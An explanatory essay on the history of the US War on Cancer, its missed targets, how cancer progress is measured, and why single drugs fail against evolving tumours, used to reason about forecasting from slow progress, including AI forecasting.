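# Does slow progress show that a problem is harder than expected? The War on Cancer, base rates and AI forecasting

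## What did the War on Cancer promise, and what could slow progress show?

The War on Cancer is the popular name for the campaign that the United States government began in 1971, when President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act. Some of the people who had pressed for the law expected a cure within years, but progress over the next half century was gradual. Doctors can now cure some cancers and control others for a long time, though there is no general cure. People often cite this history in arguments about hard problems, including arguments about how soon AI will match human abilities. They reason that many able people worked on cancer for decades without solving it, so cancer must be very hard, and anyone who promises a quick solution to a similar problem deserves doubt. Whether this reasoning holds depends on what people expected at the start and what exactly people now infer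 from the delay.

The highest expectations appeared in an advertisement that the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, a campaign group, ran in the Washington Post on 9 December 1969. Under the headline "Mr. Nixon: You Can Cure Cancer", the committee told the president that top cancer researchers had no doubt they could find the final answer, and suggested conquering the disease by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. It quoted Sidney Farber, a former president of the American Cancer Society who had shown in the late 1940s that drugs could fight acute childhood leukaemia. "We are so close to a cure for cancer," Farber said. He thought the country lacked only the will and the kind of money and planning that had put a man on the Moon. The committee was more sober about existing treatments, writing that drugs could cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer and bring temporary remission in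 17 more.

The committee shared an address with the foundation of Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s. *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977), a history of the Act, follows her and her allies as they took the idea to Congress. In 1970 both houses unanimously adopted a resolution on the subject. The sponsor's version declared the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976", and the houses changed it only slightly. Rettig remarks that nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute (the government's main cancer research agency) or the American Cancer Society spoke up to call the language preposterous, and that scientists kept quiet too. They could all benefit from the language without being held accountable for it. Senator Ralph Yarborough, who had the Senate set up an advisory panel that year, remembered experts assuring him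 that a billion dollars a year would bring an understanding of cancer's cause and cure within a decade.

In January 1971, Nixon asked for an extra $100 million to fight cancer and for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom. The Act he signed that December provided nearly $1.6 billion for cancer research over three years, according to *Nixon's War on Cancer*, an article from Fred Hutch, a Seattle cancer centre that owes its existence to the law. The money also paid for 15 new research centres, according to the National Cancer Institute.

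### Harder than whose expectation?

The programme's planners wrote more carefully than its advertisers. Benno Schmidt, a New York investor, chaired the Senate's National Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer, a group of 26 scientists and laypeople. In its report, *National Program for the Conquest of Cancer* (1970), the panel wrote that the past decade had opened more promising areas for prevention and treatment than had ever existed before. But it asked for the conquest of cancer "at the earliest possible time", a phrase that sets no deadline, and when Schmidt presented the report he read out a warning not to underestimate the difficulty. Congress was just as guarded. In the Act's opening section, *Findings and Declaration of Purpose*, it found that new leads "may significantly advance the time" when better prevention and treatment arrive. Even Nixon said at the signing ceremony,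 which Memorial Sloan Kettering has on film, that he didn't want to raise false hopes.

In a 1995 recollection that appears in Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*, Schmidt explained the caution by saying that nobody had known what cancer was, and that basic research clearly had to come before any hope of a cure. Alone, this is weak evidence, because by 1995 everybody knew that the cure hadn't come. His letters from the time are better evidence. In March 1971, nine months before the signing, he wrote to Senator Edward Kennedy on the letterhead of his firm, J. H. Whitney & Co. (1971), that critics were right to call cancer scientifically unlike the space effort, and that he wanted to copy only the way NASA was organised. He was still asking for the money then and had every reason to talk up the prospects, though conceding the point also helped him answer his critics.

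He grew blunter once the programme was running. In a letter to Nixon for the President's Cancer Panel (1973), which oversaw the effort, he listed "inordinately high expectations" in Congress and among the public as one of his greatest concerns. He explained that cancer was many diseases and probably would not have a single cure. A year later, he wrote for the President's Cancer Panel (1974) that the country was still far from being able to say when cancer would be conquered or how much it would cost.

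So whether cancer has been "harder than expected" depends on whose expectations are meant. It has plainly been harder than Farber suggested and harder than Yarborough's experts assured him. It was also harder than Nixon had hoped. In *The War against Cancer*, Nixon (1986) admitted that he and his colleagues had had high hopes of a complete cure and had been disappointed. It is less clear whether cancer has been harder than Schmidt expected. He wrote in 1973 that the programme would eliminate or control many cancers, but he gave no date, so fifty years of slow progress contradict very little of what he wrote. That isn't quite the same as foresight, because a forecast with no date can't be wrong about timing.

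It is hard to establish what working scientists expected. Time magazine reported in 1973 that many doctors rejected the idea of conquering cancer by a massive, single-minded effort. Decades later, the leukaemia specialist Fred Appelbaum told the Fred Hutch cancer center that almost every scientist had foreseen success in small increments. But he was speaking with hindsight, and Farber, who was also a scientist, had expected faster progress.

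The boldest promises also depended on funding. Farber wanted a budget on the scale of the Moon landing's, and Yarborough's experts had specified a billion dollars a year. According to the President's Cancer Panel, the National Cancer Institute spent $181 million in 1970 and $589 million in 1974. The federal cancer budget was $1.25 billion in 1985, according to Nixon, but inflation had by then offset much of the increase. A defender of the experts could therefore argue that nobody tested their forecast with the funding it assumed, at least in the 1970s, but this argument weakens with each further decade of large budgets.

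### The later targets

Officials and charities kept setting target dates after 1976. In 1986 the National Cancer Institute resolved to halve the cancer death rate by 2000, as Friedman (2009) recounts in *The Promise of Comprehensive Cancer Control*. Ten years later the American Cancer Society set a similar goal for 2015, and it published the result in American Cancer Society (2016). Andrew von Eschenbach, then director of the National Cancer Institute, announced the most ambitious target in 2003. He defended it the next year in a talk covered by Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *National Cancer Institute director envisions end of suffering, death from cancer* (2004). Two further goals are still open, one set by the American Cancer Society (2019) and the other by the Cancer Moonshot, a federal programme restarted in 2022. *Shooting for the Moon*, a Canadian modelling study, is patterned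 on the Moonshot.

| Who set the target | Year set | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cancer Institute | 1986 | Halve the death rate by 2000 | Missed; clearly out of reach by the mid-1990s |
| American Cancer Society | 1996 | Halve the death rate between 1990 and 2015 | Missed; the rate fell 26% |
| Andrew von Eschenbach | 2003 | End suffering and death from cancer by 2015 | Missed |
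| American Cancer Society | 2019 | Cut the death rate 40% between 2015 and 2035 | Open |
| US government (Cancer Moonshot) | 2022 | Halve the death rate over 25 years | Open |

The first three rows show missed targets, which are not necessarily failed forecasts. The researchers who reviewed the 1996 goal for the American Cancer Society held that the best goals stretch the limits of what renewed effort might achieve. People who set goals this way will miss many of them, so the misses are weak evidence that the problem surprised anyone. Von Eschenbach, however, did make a forecast that failed. He told his audience at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that he had not a shred of doubt that his aim would be achieved, though he limited that aim to ending death and suffering from cancer and said he didn't know when cancer itself would disappear.

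Meeting a target for the death rate also depends on more than the difficulty of the science. *Shooting for the Moon* simulated Canadian cancer deaths up to 2050 and found that less exposure to known risks, together with more screening, could prevent about 33% of them. New discoveries would have to provide only the remaining 16 or 17 percentage points of a 50% cut. Canada could therefore miss such a target because people kept smoking.

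### Three conclusions from one delay

People draw at least three conclusions from this history: that cancer was harder than people first thought, that it is still far from solved, and that progress against it will stay slow. People often present these together, as if they were one claim, and it's easy to move from the first to the others without noticing.

Difficulty here means the total effort a problem turns out to need. A problem that needs 10,000 researcher-years would take a hundred researchers a century, or a thousand researchers a decade. A long wait can therefore mean that a problem is hard, or that it is only moderately hard but few people worked on it.

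Suppose a crew sets out to dig a tunnel 1,000 metres long. They expect clay, which they can dig at 100 metres a month, so they plan for ten months. Instead they hit granite and manage only 25 metres a month. After three years they have dug 900 metres, and the last 100 metres are clay. The tunnel was harder than the crew expected, since it has already taken more than three times the planned effort. But it is only a month from finished, and the crew is about to dig four times as fast.

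The crew could not have learned this from their log of monthly distances. The log for those three years would be the same if the remaining rock were granite. They needed the length of the tunnel to know how much was left, and a survey of the rock ahead to know how fast they would go.

Nobody knows how much work remains in cancer research. This makes predicting future progress from the past pace more tempting, because there is so little else to go on, but also less reliable. The past pace does carry some information. If a problem has proved harder than expected, we should raise our estimate of the difficulty that remains. But we needn't raise it much, and other evidence, such as better tools or signs that the remaining problems are different, can outweigh it.

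### Forecasting from similar cases

A claim that a problem is far from solved, or that progress will stay slow, is a forecast, and there are two broad ways to make one. A couple planning a new kitchen could rely on their builder, who adds up the steps from demolition to tiling and gets six weeks. They could also ask ten neighbours who have had the same work done, and find that eight of them waited more than three months. The neighbours' kitchens are the couple's reference class, the set of past cases to which they compare their own. The eight in ten is a base rate, which is how often (or, in other cases, how fast) an outcome has occurred in the reference class. If the couple forecast from the neighbours' kitchens and set the builder's plan aside, they are taking the outside view.

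The planning fallacy is the tendency to forecast a project from its own plan, and so to expect it to take less time than similar projects took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the 1970s. People make this mistake even when they know their earlier projects ran late.

The campaigners of 1969 did take an outside view of a sort, although Farber's remark looks like a textbook case of the inside view. The Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer compared cancer to smallpox, diphtheria and polio, which had become almost nonexistent. Rettig records that Senator Jacob Javits also hoped to do for cancer what the Salk vaccine had done for polio. If those diseases are the right reference class, a cure within years is a reasonable guess. Schmidt's point that cancer is many diseases with many causes is in effect an argument against that reference class.

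Forecasters could also have looked at the past trend in cancer deaths. By Rettig's figures, the age-adjusted death rate (deaths per 100,000 people, corrected for changes in the population's age mix) rose from 112 in 1930 to 130 in 1968. The National Cancer Institute's target of halving the rate by 2000 required it to fall by nearly 5% every year from 1986. A forecaster who looked only at the base rate would have rejected the target as soon as it was announced.

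The American Cancer Society based its 2035 goal on observed rates. Between 2001 and 2015, the cancer death rate fell by 1.5% a year in the whole population and by 2.6% a year among college graduates. If the general trend continued for twenty years, the death rate would fall by about 26% in total. The Society's researchers instead assumed that from 2020 the rate would fall as fast for everyone as it had for graduates, which gave a 38.3% reduction, and they rounded that up to 40%. The difference between 26% and 38% comes entirely from the choice of reference class. Base rates can't show whether the whole country belongs in the graduates' class, because that depends on whether everyone else comes to smoke as little, attend as many screenings and get as good care as graduates do.

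## How slow has progress against cancer been?

To derive its 2035 goal from past rates, the American Cancer Society first had to choose which rate to follow. Several are available, and they lead to different conclusions about progress. *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986), by John Bailar, a biostatistician at Harvard, and Elaine Smith, of the University of Iowa's medical center, compares the main ones for the United States. The last two rows of the table cover white patients only.

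| Measure | Period | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cancer deaths | 1962–1982 | 278,562 | 433,795 | +56% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 1962–1982 | 151.0 | 188.8 | +25% |
| Deaths per 100,000, age-adjusted | 1962–1982 | 170.2 | 185.1 | +8.7% |
| New cases per 100,000, age-adjusted | 1973–1981 | 368.2 | 399.4 | +8.5% |
| Five-year relative survival | 1973–1978 | 46.8% | 49.2% | +5.1% |

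Someone could cite the first row to call the war on cancer a disaster, or the last row to call it a success.

The number of cancer deaths grows with the population, so it is a poor measure of medical progress. Deaths per 100,000 people (the crude rate) account for population growth, but they still rise as a population ages, because cancer kills old people far more often than young ones. Statisticians therefore calculate a rate for each age group and combine the rates using the age mix of one fixed year. In a hypothetical country, cancer kills 50 of every 100,000 people under 65 each year and 1,000 of every 100,000 older people, and one person in ten is over 65. The crude rate is 145. A generation later, the rate in each group has fallen by a tenth, to 45 and 900, but one person in five is now over 65, so the crude rate has risen to 216. With the old age mix, it would have fallen to 130.5.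 This is the age-adjusted mortality rate, and it is the only one of these measures that reflects the one-tenth fall in risk at each age.

Incidence is the number of new diagnoses per 100,000 people in a year. Five-year relative survival compares patients' survival with that of similar people who don't have cancer. If 60% of patients are alive five years after diagnosis, and 90% of similar people are alive after the same period, relative survival is 60 divided by 90, or 67%.

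### How survival can rise without saving a life

Cancer survival rates can rise without anyone living longer, because survival is measured from diagnosis and doctors can diagnose a cancer earlier. Suppose a hundred people will all die of a cancer at 70. If doctors find the tumours when the patients are 67, none of them survives five years after diagnosis, so five-year survival is 0%. If a new scan finds the same tumours at 64, five-year survival is 100%, even though all the patients still die at 70. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias.

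Screening can also find growths that look like cancer under the microscope but would never have harmed anyone, which is called overdiagnosis. Suppose a town has 100 dangerous cancers a year, and 40 of the patients survive five years. A new test then also finds 100 harmless growths a year, and all of those patients are alive five years later. Five-year survival rises from 40% to 70% (140 of 200 patients) and recorded incidence doubles, but 60 patients still die within five years.

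Bailar and Smith described real cases in which recorded incidence or survival rose with little or no change in deaths. In 1974 the public learned that the wives of the US president and vice president had breast cancer, and a campaign for screening followed. Recorded breast cancers jumped for a single year, with no matching change in deaths. In trials of lung cancer screening, doctors found more cancers in the screened group and found them earlier. Recorded survival was much better in that group, but overall mortality hardly differed from that of the unscreened group. Prostate cancer was a later, larger example. Its recorded incidence doubled between 1974 and 1990 as a blood test for it spread, and Bailar and Gornik (1997), in *Cancer Undefeated*, could see no effect on deaths at that point.

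Survival rates can also understate progress. Screening for cervical cancer finds abnormal tissue that surgeons remove before it turns into cancer, so the patients it saves never enter the survival statistics. Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* that this screening prevented 160,000 American deaths in 45 years, or 43% of the cervical cancer deaths that would otherwise have occurred. Yet cervical cancer is one of only two common cancers for which survival has not improved since 1975, according to the American Cancer Society's *People Are Now Living Longer After a Cancer Diagnosis*.

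Death rates avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on when the cancer was diagnosed. Bailar consistently argued for using them, and his critics have largely come to agree. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) calls death rates the best measure of progress, for much the same reason Bailar gave. The society still headlined that year's press release with a survival figure.

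### The verdict of 1986

Age-adjusted mortality had risen by 8.7% in twenty years, and Bailar and Smith concluded that the country was losing the war on cancer. Some colleagues wanted to exclude lung cancer because its rise dominated the total. Doing so turned an 8% rise since 1950 into a 13% fall. But deaths from stomach and cervical cancer had been falling for reasons that had little to do with treatment. With those excluded as well, the rate hardly changed, from 130.1 in 1950 to 128.9 in 1980. This is the paper's most useful comparison for judging how fast treatment was improving, and it is bleak. Bailar and Smith wrote that some 35 years of effort aimed mostly at treatment "must be judged a qualified failure".

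They qualified it because there had been real successes. Cancer deaths among people under 30 had dropped notably, for example, but this group accounted for only 1 or 2% of the total. They also granted that mortality might have been different without the research.

The replies were heated, but some made good points. Peter Greenwald, who ran the National Cancer Institute's prevention division, objected that one statistic could not sum up work on prevention, screening and treatment. He saw "cautious success and not failure", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuracy of Critical Report Questioned*, and expected the previous five years' surge in basic research to affect death rates only much later. Vincent DeVita, the institute's director, and David Korn of Stanford made a similar point about delay in a letter. They wrote that, for many cancers, deaths in 1982 reflected diagnosis and treatment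 from 1972 to 1975, when the enlarged programme had barely started.

Deborah del Junco and John Annegers, of the University of Texas, criticized averaging death rates across ages. Between 1950 and 1980 the cancer death rate fell by 31% among people aged 30 to 34 and rose by 21% among people aged 65 to 69. Excluding lung, stomach and cervical cancer, the rate fell in every age group they listed below 65. They thought treatment might be working in younger patients, and that part of the rise among older people might come from doctors recording cancer more accurately on death certificates.

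Bailar and Smith answered that percentages exaggerated the progress among younger people. The 31% fall meant about 8 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, while the 21% rise meant 125 more. On delay, they pointed out that most people who die of cancer do so within two or three years of diagnosis, so any major improvement in treatment by 1981 should have shown up in the deaths of 1983, but none did. They named breast cancer as the main exception, and it accounted for 9% of cancer deaths.

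Their answer on the arithmetic is convincing, but their answer on delay is less so, because the time from diagnosis to death is only part of the wait. New treatments also take years to reach ordinary patients. Ezra Greenspan, a New York oncologist, wrote that drug treatment after breast surgery dated from the mid-1970s but had spread widely only in the 1980s. In a 1985 survey of 634 oncologists, fewer than 35% used the more aggressive drug combination even for younger women. A treatment can't have its full effect on national death rates until most doctors have adopted it.

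### The 1997 paper as a forecast

Eleven years later Bailar repeated the analysis with Heather Gornik, a colleague at the University of Chicago. Age-adjusted mortality rose 6% between 1970 and 1994, from 189.6 to 200.9 per 100,000, though it had fallen 1% since peaking at 203.0 in 1991. Between 1970 and 1994 the rate fell by about 25% among people under 55 and rose by 15 to 20% among older people, who account for most of the deaths. Bailar and Gornik credited treatment with much better prospects for children, whose death rates from each major type of cancer had halved since the 1970s. But children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the country's 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993. Based on overall mortality, Bailar and Gornik saw little reason to change the 1986 conclusion.

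Even the size of the recent fall depended on a technical choice. The National Cancer Institute (1997) put it at 2.6%, using one more year of data than Bailar and Gornik and weighting the age groups by the 1970 population instead of the 1990 one. The 1970 population was younger, and because the gains had gone mostly to younger people, using it makes the decline look steeper. The institute acknowledged that no rigid scientific rule dictates which population to use.

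*Cancer Undefeated* also made two predictions that can be checked against what happened later. The first was that mortality would keep falling. Even if it rose again for a while, the paper said, the decline would surely resume within a few years because people had been giving up smoking for decades. The second prediction, about treatment, was sceptical. The paper accepted that the new optimism about molecular medicine might prove justified, but likened it to earlier enthusiasm for chemotherapy, tumour viruses and immunology, and called it prudent to doubt that marvellous treatments were just waiting to be discovered. Bailar was blunter on ABC News, where he said he was no longer convinced there were wonderful cures to find, according to The Cancer Letter's *In Aftermath Of NEJM Article* (1997).

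Officials at the National Cancer Institute accepted the figures but disputed the conclusions drawn from them. Barnett Kramer, a deputy director of its prevention division, told The Cancer Letter that the central issue was whether one can predict the future from the past alone, and that in science one often can't. He added that many measures take years to affect a whole population, so a modest fall so far did not rule out a faster one later. Richard Klausner, the institute's director, made the same argument to a Senate committee in *Progress Against Cancer* (Klausner 1997). He recalled critics who had said that people would never fly, never wipe out smallpox and never cure a child with leukaemia.

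Klausner's examples prove little, because he picked cases in which the critics were wrong. Somebody defending a hopeless programme could give the same examples. Kramer's argument is better, since he gave a specific reason to expect a change of pace. Klausner was also more persuasive when he discussed each cancer separately. He attributed the fall in lung cancer to less smoking, the fall in colorectal cancer largely to early detection, and most of the fall in breast cancer to drugs given after surgery.

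Cancer mortality fell by 34% between its 1991 peak and 2023, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). The charity estimates that 4.8 million more people would have died if the rate had stayed at its peak. Bailar and Gornik were right about the direction and largely right about the reason. The share of Americans who smoke dropped from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023, according to CancerNetwork's *Report Finds Seventy Percent 5 Year Survival Rate for All Cancers Combined*.

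Kramer was right that the pace could speed up. If mortality had kept falling at the rate Bailar and Gornik measured between 1991 and 1994, it would have dropped by about a tenth by 2023. At the National Cancer Institute's higher rate, it would have dropped by about a fifth. Extending the trend since 1970 would have given an even worse forecast, because mortality had risen over that period. Bailar and Gornik avoided this error by not extending the trend. They knew that lung cancer follows smoking by decades and that smoking had already declined, so they could predict part of the future from data they already had.

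Their doubts about treatment are harder to judge, because they set no threshold or date and allowed that they might be wrong. The figures in *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026), the American Cancer Society's annual survey, mostly count against those doubts. Five-year relative survival for all cancers combined reached 70% among people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, up from 63% in the mid-1990s, and the largest gains came in the deadliest cancers.

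| Cancer | Five-year survival, mid-1990s | Diagnoses of 2015–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow) | 32% | 62% |
| Liver | 7% | 22% |
| Lung, all stages | 15% | 28% |
| Lung, metastatic | 2% | 10% |
| Melanoma, metastatic | 16% | 35% |
| Rectum, metastatic | 8% | 18% |
| All cancers, metastatic | 17% | 35% |

A metastatic cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. The warnings above about survival figures apply here too. Looking only at metastatic patients removes some of the distortion, since harmless growths don't spread, but survival rates can still rise without any more patients surviving, through what epidemiologists call stage migration. For example, suppose 100 patients have cancer that seems confined to one region, but 20 of them have distant tumours too small to see. Four of those 20 will survive five years, as will 48 of the other 80, so the group's survival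 rate is 52%. Among another 100 patients, whose distant tumours are visible, 5 will survive. If a better scanner reveals the hidden tumours, the 20 patients are counted as metastatic instead. Survival then rises from 52% to 60% in the regional group and from 5% to 7.5% in the metastatic group, but the total number of survivors is still 57.

Better scanning has probably produced some of the gains in the table, but it can hardly have produced all of them. Moving patients between stages cannot change survival for a whole disease, yet survival for myeloma as a whole nearly doubled, and doctors don't routinely screen healthy people for it. Lung cancer deaths also started to fall faster. Among American men they fell by 2.3% a year from 1999 to 2011 and by 4.4% a year from 2012 to 2024, according to *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers*. The timing fits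 the arrival of new drugs, though less smoking also contributed. Some of these drugs turn the immune system against tumours, and Bailar and Gornik had listed immunology among past enthusiasms.

But nine in ten people with metastatic lung cancer still die within five years. Rebecca Siegel, the lead author of the American Cancer Society's survey, speaks of turning many cancers from a death sentence into a chronic disease. That is a large benefit, but it isn't the universal cure that Bailar doubted. It seems fair to say that he and Gornik were too pessimistic about treatments that extend life, but that nobody has yet refuted them about cures.

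They forecast the effect of smoking from a known cause that was already at work, but based their forecast for treatment on its record, reasoning that earlier hopes had failed and the new ones sounded much the same. The forecast based on the record turned out to be less accurate, at least for the deadliest cancers.

### Where the saved lives came from

Goddard and colleagues, a team that included researchers at the National Cancer Institute, tried to separate the effects of prevention, screening and treatment on deaths from five cancers. They simulated the American population from 1975 to 2020 under several scenarios, then compared the number of deaths in each. One scenario kept screening and treatment as they were in 1975, and the others added better treatment alone, screening alone, or both. For lung cancer, they compared actual smoking habits with those before the US Surgeon General's 1964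 report on the dangers of tobacco.

| Cancer | Deaths averted | Through prevention or screening | Through better treatment | Averted by treatment, as a share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3,450,000 | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Breast (women) | 1,030,000 | 25% | 75% | 28% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | 79% | 21% | 6% |
| Prostate | 360,000 | 56% | 44% | 17% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | 100% | negligible | negligible |

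The total is 5.94 million deaths averted, 80% of them through prevention and screening. This supports Bailar's case for moving money from treatment to prevention less than it first appears to, because tobacco control accounts for most of the total. Without lung cancer, the total falls to about 2.5 million and treatment's share rises from 20% to about 46%.

The results for breast and colorectal cancer match what Klausner told the Senate in 1997 and lend weight to Greenspan's 1986 complaint. Treatment averted about 770,000 deaths from breast cancer, the one major cancer for which Bailar and Smith had conceded a long delay. Some of those treatments already existed when they wrote, and their results were still to come. Prostate cancer complicates the story of overdiagnosis, because the blood test that inflated incidence by finding many harmless growths also averted about 200,000 deaths, according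 to the model.

Three choices in the method affect the split. The first is the order of counting, which matters because some patients would have survived with either screening or treatment alone. Suppose screening alone would save 30 people, treatment alone 40, and both together 55. Goddard and colleagues would credit treatment with 40 and screening with the 15 it added. Counting in the other order would give screening 30 and treatment 25, so for breast cancer their order favours treatment. Their choice of cancers probably lowers treatment's share, because the five they studied account for only 42% of cancer deaths, and the rest include myeloma, childhood leukaemia and other diseases in which drugs have made much of the difference. They also counted new lung cancer drugs only from 2014 to 2020.

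Prevention also accounts for much of the progress in other countries. La Vecchia, Negri and Carioli (2021), in *Progress in cancer epidemiology*, estimated that the European Union avoided 4.96 million cancer deaths between 1989 and 2021. A third of these were from stomach cancer, which has declined around the world mainly because fewer people get it, for reasons nobody fully understands. Almost another quarter were from lung cancer in men, while there was no reduction in lung cancer deaths among women. *Progress in site-specific cancer mortality in Canada over the last 70 years* likewise attributes most of the progress to preventive measures and cheap screening tests.

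This weakens the usual argument that the death rate shows how difficult cancer is. The American Cancer Society attributes the rise in mortality during most of the twentieth century to the smoking epidemic, so the rise is poor evidence that laboratory research was making no progress. The same reasoning applies to much of the 34% fall since 1991, which is little evidence of success in the laboratory.

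The last column of the table comes closer to what people mean when they say a cure has been slow to arrive. In the model, nearly 17 million people would have died of the five cancers between 1975 and 2020 if nothing had improved. Better treatment prevented about 1.2 million of those deaths, or 7%. That figure understates what doctors can do today, because it averages over 45 years and many of the best drugs came late. Even so, it is small compared with the hopes of 1971. The share ranges from more than a quarter of expected deaths in breast cancer to almost none in cervical cancer.

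### Slow compared with what?

The cancer death rate fell 34% in the 32 years after 1991, or about 1.3% a year. At that pace, it would halve in about 53 years, around 2044. The Cancer Moonshot's goal of halving the rate in 25 years requires a fall of about 2.7% a year, roughly twice as fast.

But starting from 1991 makes progress look faster, because mortality peaked that year. An assessment of the National Cancer Act would start around 1970. By Bailar and Gornik's figures, mortality was 7% higher in 1991 than in 1970, so the fall since 1991 leaves it roughly 29% below the 1970 level. This estimate is rough because it joins two series that weight the age groups differently. It implies an average fall of about 0.65% a year over 53 years, and at that rate mortality would take more than a century to halve.

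Comparing cancer with other diseases gives a measure of progress that doesn't depend on what people hoped for. Between 1964 and 1979, American death rates fell by 26% for heart disease and 42% for stroke, while the rate for cancer rose by 7%. David Mann, a physician who cited these figures in reply to Bailar and Smith, suggested that the two trends were connected, because people who no longer died of heart attacks lived long enough to die of cancer. Age adjustment should remove most of that effect, so progress against cancer really was slower than progress against heart disease and stroke in those years.

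Progress against cancer has lagged by less since then. Worldwide, age-adjusted death rates fell by 21% for cancer between 1990 and 2021, compared with 34% for cardiovascular disease and 37% for chronic lung disease, according to *Burden and temporal trends of non-communicable diseases from 1990 to 2021*. The rate rose by 15% for diabetes and kidney disease and hardly changed for neurological disorders. In *Trends in obesity-related cardiovascular and cancer mortality in Switzerland 1995-2019*, which also counts diseases that only contributed to a death, the rate among men fell by 52% for cardiovascular disease and 43% for cancer. By these comparisons, progress against cancer has been slower than in the most successful fields of medicine and faster than in several others.

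The ranking of diseases by rate of progress has also changed over time. From 1999 to 2011, deaths from ischaemic heart disease (the kind caused by blocked arteries) fell by 4.4% a year among American men, nearly twice as fast as deaths from lung cancer. From 2012 to 2024, they fell by 2.0% a year, while lung cancer deaths fell by 4.4%. A forecaster who relied on recent trends in 2011 would have wrongly expected heart disease deaths to keep falling faster than lung cancer deaths.

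## Why has cancer been hard, and could AI speed up the work?

A forecaster can do better than extend a trend by asking why progress has been slow. There are at least four possible reasons. The problem may be hard. Too few people may have worked on it, or they may have had too little money. They may have aimed at the wrong thing, such as late treatment when prevention would have saved more people. Or the delay may come from outside the science, such as from trials and patents. These reasons lead to different forecasts. More money helps if the problem has been neglected, but helps less if it is hard. A discovery won't reach patients quickly if trials take as long as before.

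### One name for many diseases

A cell turns cancerous when faults in its genes make it keep dividing. These faults differ between organs, and Transformer, a news site about AI, counts more than 200 resulting diseases. A drug that blocks one faulty protein does nothing against a tumour that doesn't depend on that protein. Doctors have therefore made much more progress against some cancers than others, as these approximate figures show.

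| Cancer | Main advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acute lymphoblastic leukaemia in children | Drug combinations, from the 1960s | About 90% survive five years; almost none did in the 1950s |
| Hodgkin's disease (a cancer of the lymph system) | Radiation and drug combinations, from the 1960s | Nearly 90% survive five years |
| Testicular cancer | Combinations based on the drug cisplatin, from the 1970s | About 95% survive five years |
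| Chronic myeloid leukaemia | Imatinib, approved in 2001 | Near-normal life expectancy for most patients who respond |
| Cervical cancer | Screening, then a vaccine against the virus HPV | Nearly 90% fewer cases among English women offered the vaccine at 12 or 13 |
| Pancreatic cancer | Modest gains from chemotherapy | About 13% survive five years |
| Glioblastoma (a brain tumour) | A drug that adds a few months | Fewer than 10% survive five years |

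An average across such diseases can be misleading. Suppose ten cancers each kill 1,000 people a year, and every decade researchers find a complete cure for one of them. Total deaths fall slowly and steadily, from 10,000 a year to 9,000 after the first decade and 8,000 after the second, but each cancer kills 1,000 people a year until it is cured and then kills none. A forecaster who applied the average to one of the uncured cancers, such as pancreatic cancer, would expect its deaths to fall by a tenth in the next decade, but in this example they can only stay at 1,000 a year or fall to zero.

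The average also changes its meaning over time, because researchers tend to solve the easier cancers first. Those that remain are harder than the original set, which is a reason to expect slower progress unless better tools make up for it.

Some of the solved cancers had an unusually simple cause. HPV causes nearly all cervical cancer, so a vaccine against the virus prevents most cases. Chronic myeloid leukaemia usually starts with one genetic accident that produces an abnormal chromosome, the Philadelphia chromosome, and imatinib blocks the resulting protein. Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* that four decades still passed between the discovery of the chromosome and the first drug of this kind. In 1995, an observer would have seen 35 years of research since the discovery and no approved drug based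 on it, even though imatinib was only six years from approval.

### Why one drug is rarely enough

Most tumours evolve while doctors treat them. Cells sometimes make errors when they copy their DNA, and occasionally an error makes a cell resistant to a drug. The drug kills the cells around it, but the resistant cell keeps multiplying. Bozic and colleagues used a model based on tumour growth in melanoma patients to calculate how many resistant cells a tumour already contains when treatment starts.

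By a common rule of thumb, a tumour one centimetre across holds about a billion cells. In the model, the average cell divides about once a week, and cells die almost as fast as they divide, so the tumour grows by only 1% a day. It takes about five years to grow from one cell to a billion, and in that time a typical line of cells divides about 250 times. Each division has about a one in a billion chance of producing any particular mutation, so by the end about 250 cells in a billion carry it. Any one of around 50 mutations can make a cell resistant to a typical targeted drug, so the tumour holds about 12,500 resistant cells, or 12,700 without the rounding.

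The expected number of resistant cells is X ≈ Mnμ, with μ = (u/s) ln(Ms) and s = 1 − d/b. Here M is the number of cells in the tumour, n is the number of mutations that defeat the drug, u is the chance of a given mutation at each division, and b and d are the daily rates at which cells divide and die. With M = 10⁹, n = 50, u = 10⁻⁹, b = 0.14 and d = 0.13, μ is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

So a single drug can kill more than 99.99% of the tumour's cells and still fail. The scan looks clear for a while, then the tumour grows back from the 12,700 surviving cells.

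If the patient takes two drugs at once and no single mutation defeats both, a cell needs one of 50 mutations against the first drug and one of 50 against the second to resist them both. The chance of that is about 12.7 in a million multiplied by itself, or 1.6 in ten billion. The expected number of resistant cells in the tumour drops from 12,700 to 0.16. Another of the paper's formulas implies that only about 4 in 1,000 tumours contain any such cells, although those few contain dozens.

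The second drug loses most of its value if even one mutation defeats both drugs:

| Treatment of a billion-cell tumour | Resistant cells expected at the start | Chance of eradicating the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 12,700 | Practically none |
| Two drugs at once, one mutation defeats both | 253 | 26% |
| Two drugs at once, no mutation defeats both | 0.16 | 99.9% |

Timing also matters. Doctors often give a second drug only after the first has stopped working. By then the 12,700 surviving cells have grown into a new tumour in which every cell resists the first drug and thousands also resist the second. In the simulations, giving the same two drugs one after the other failed every time.

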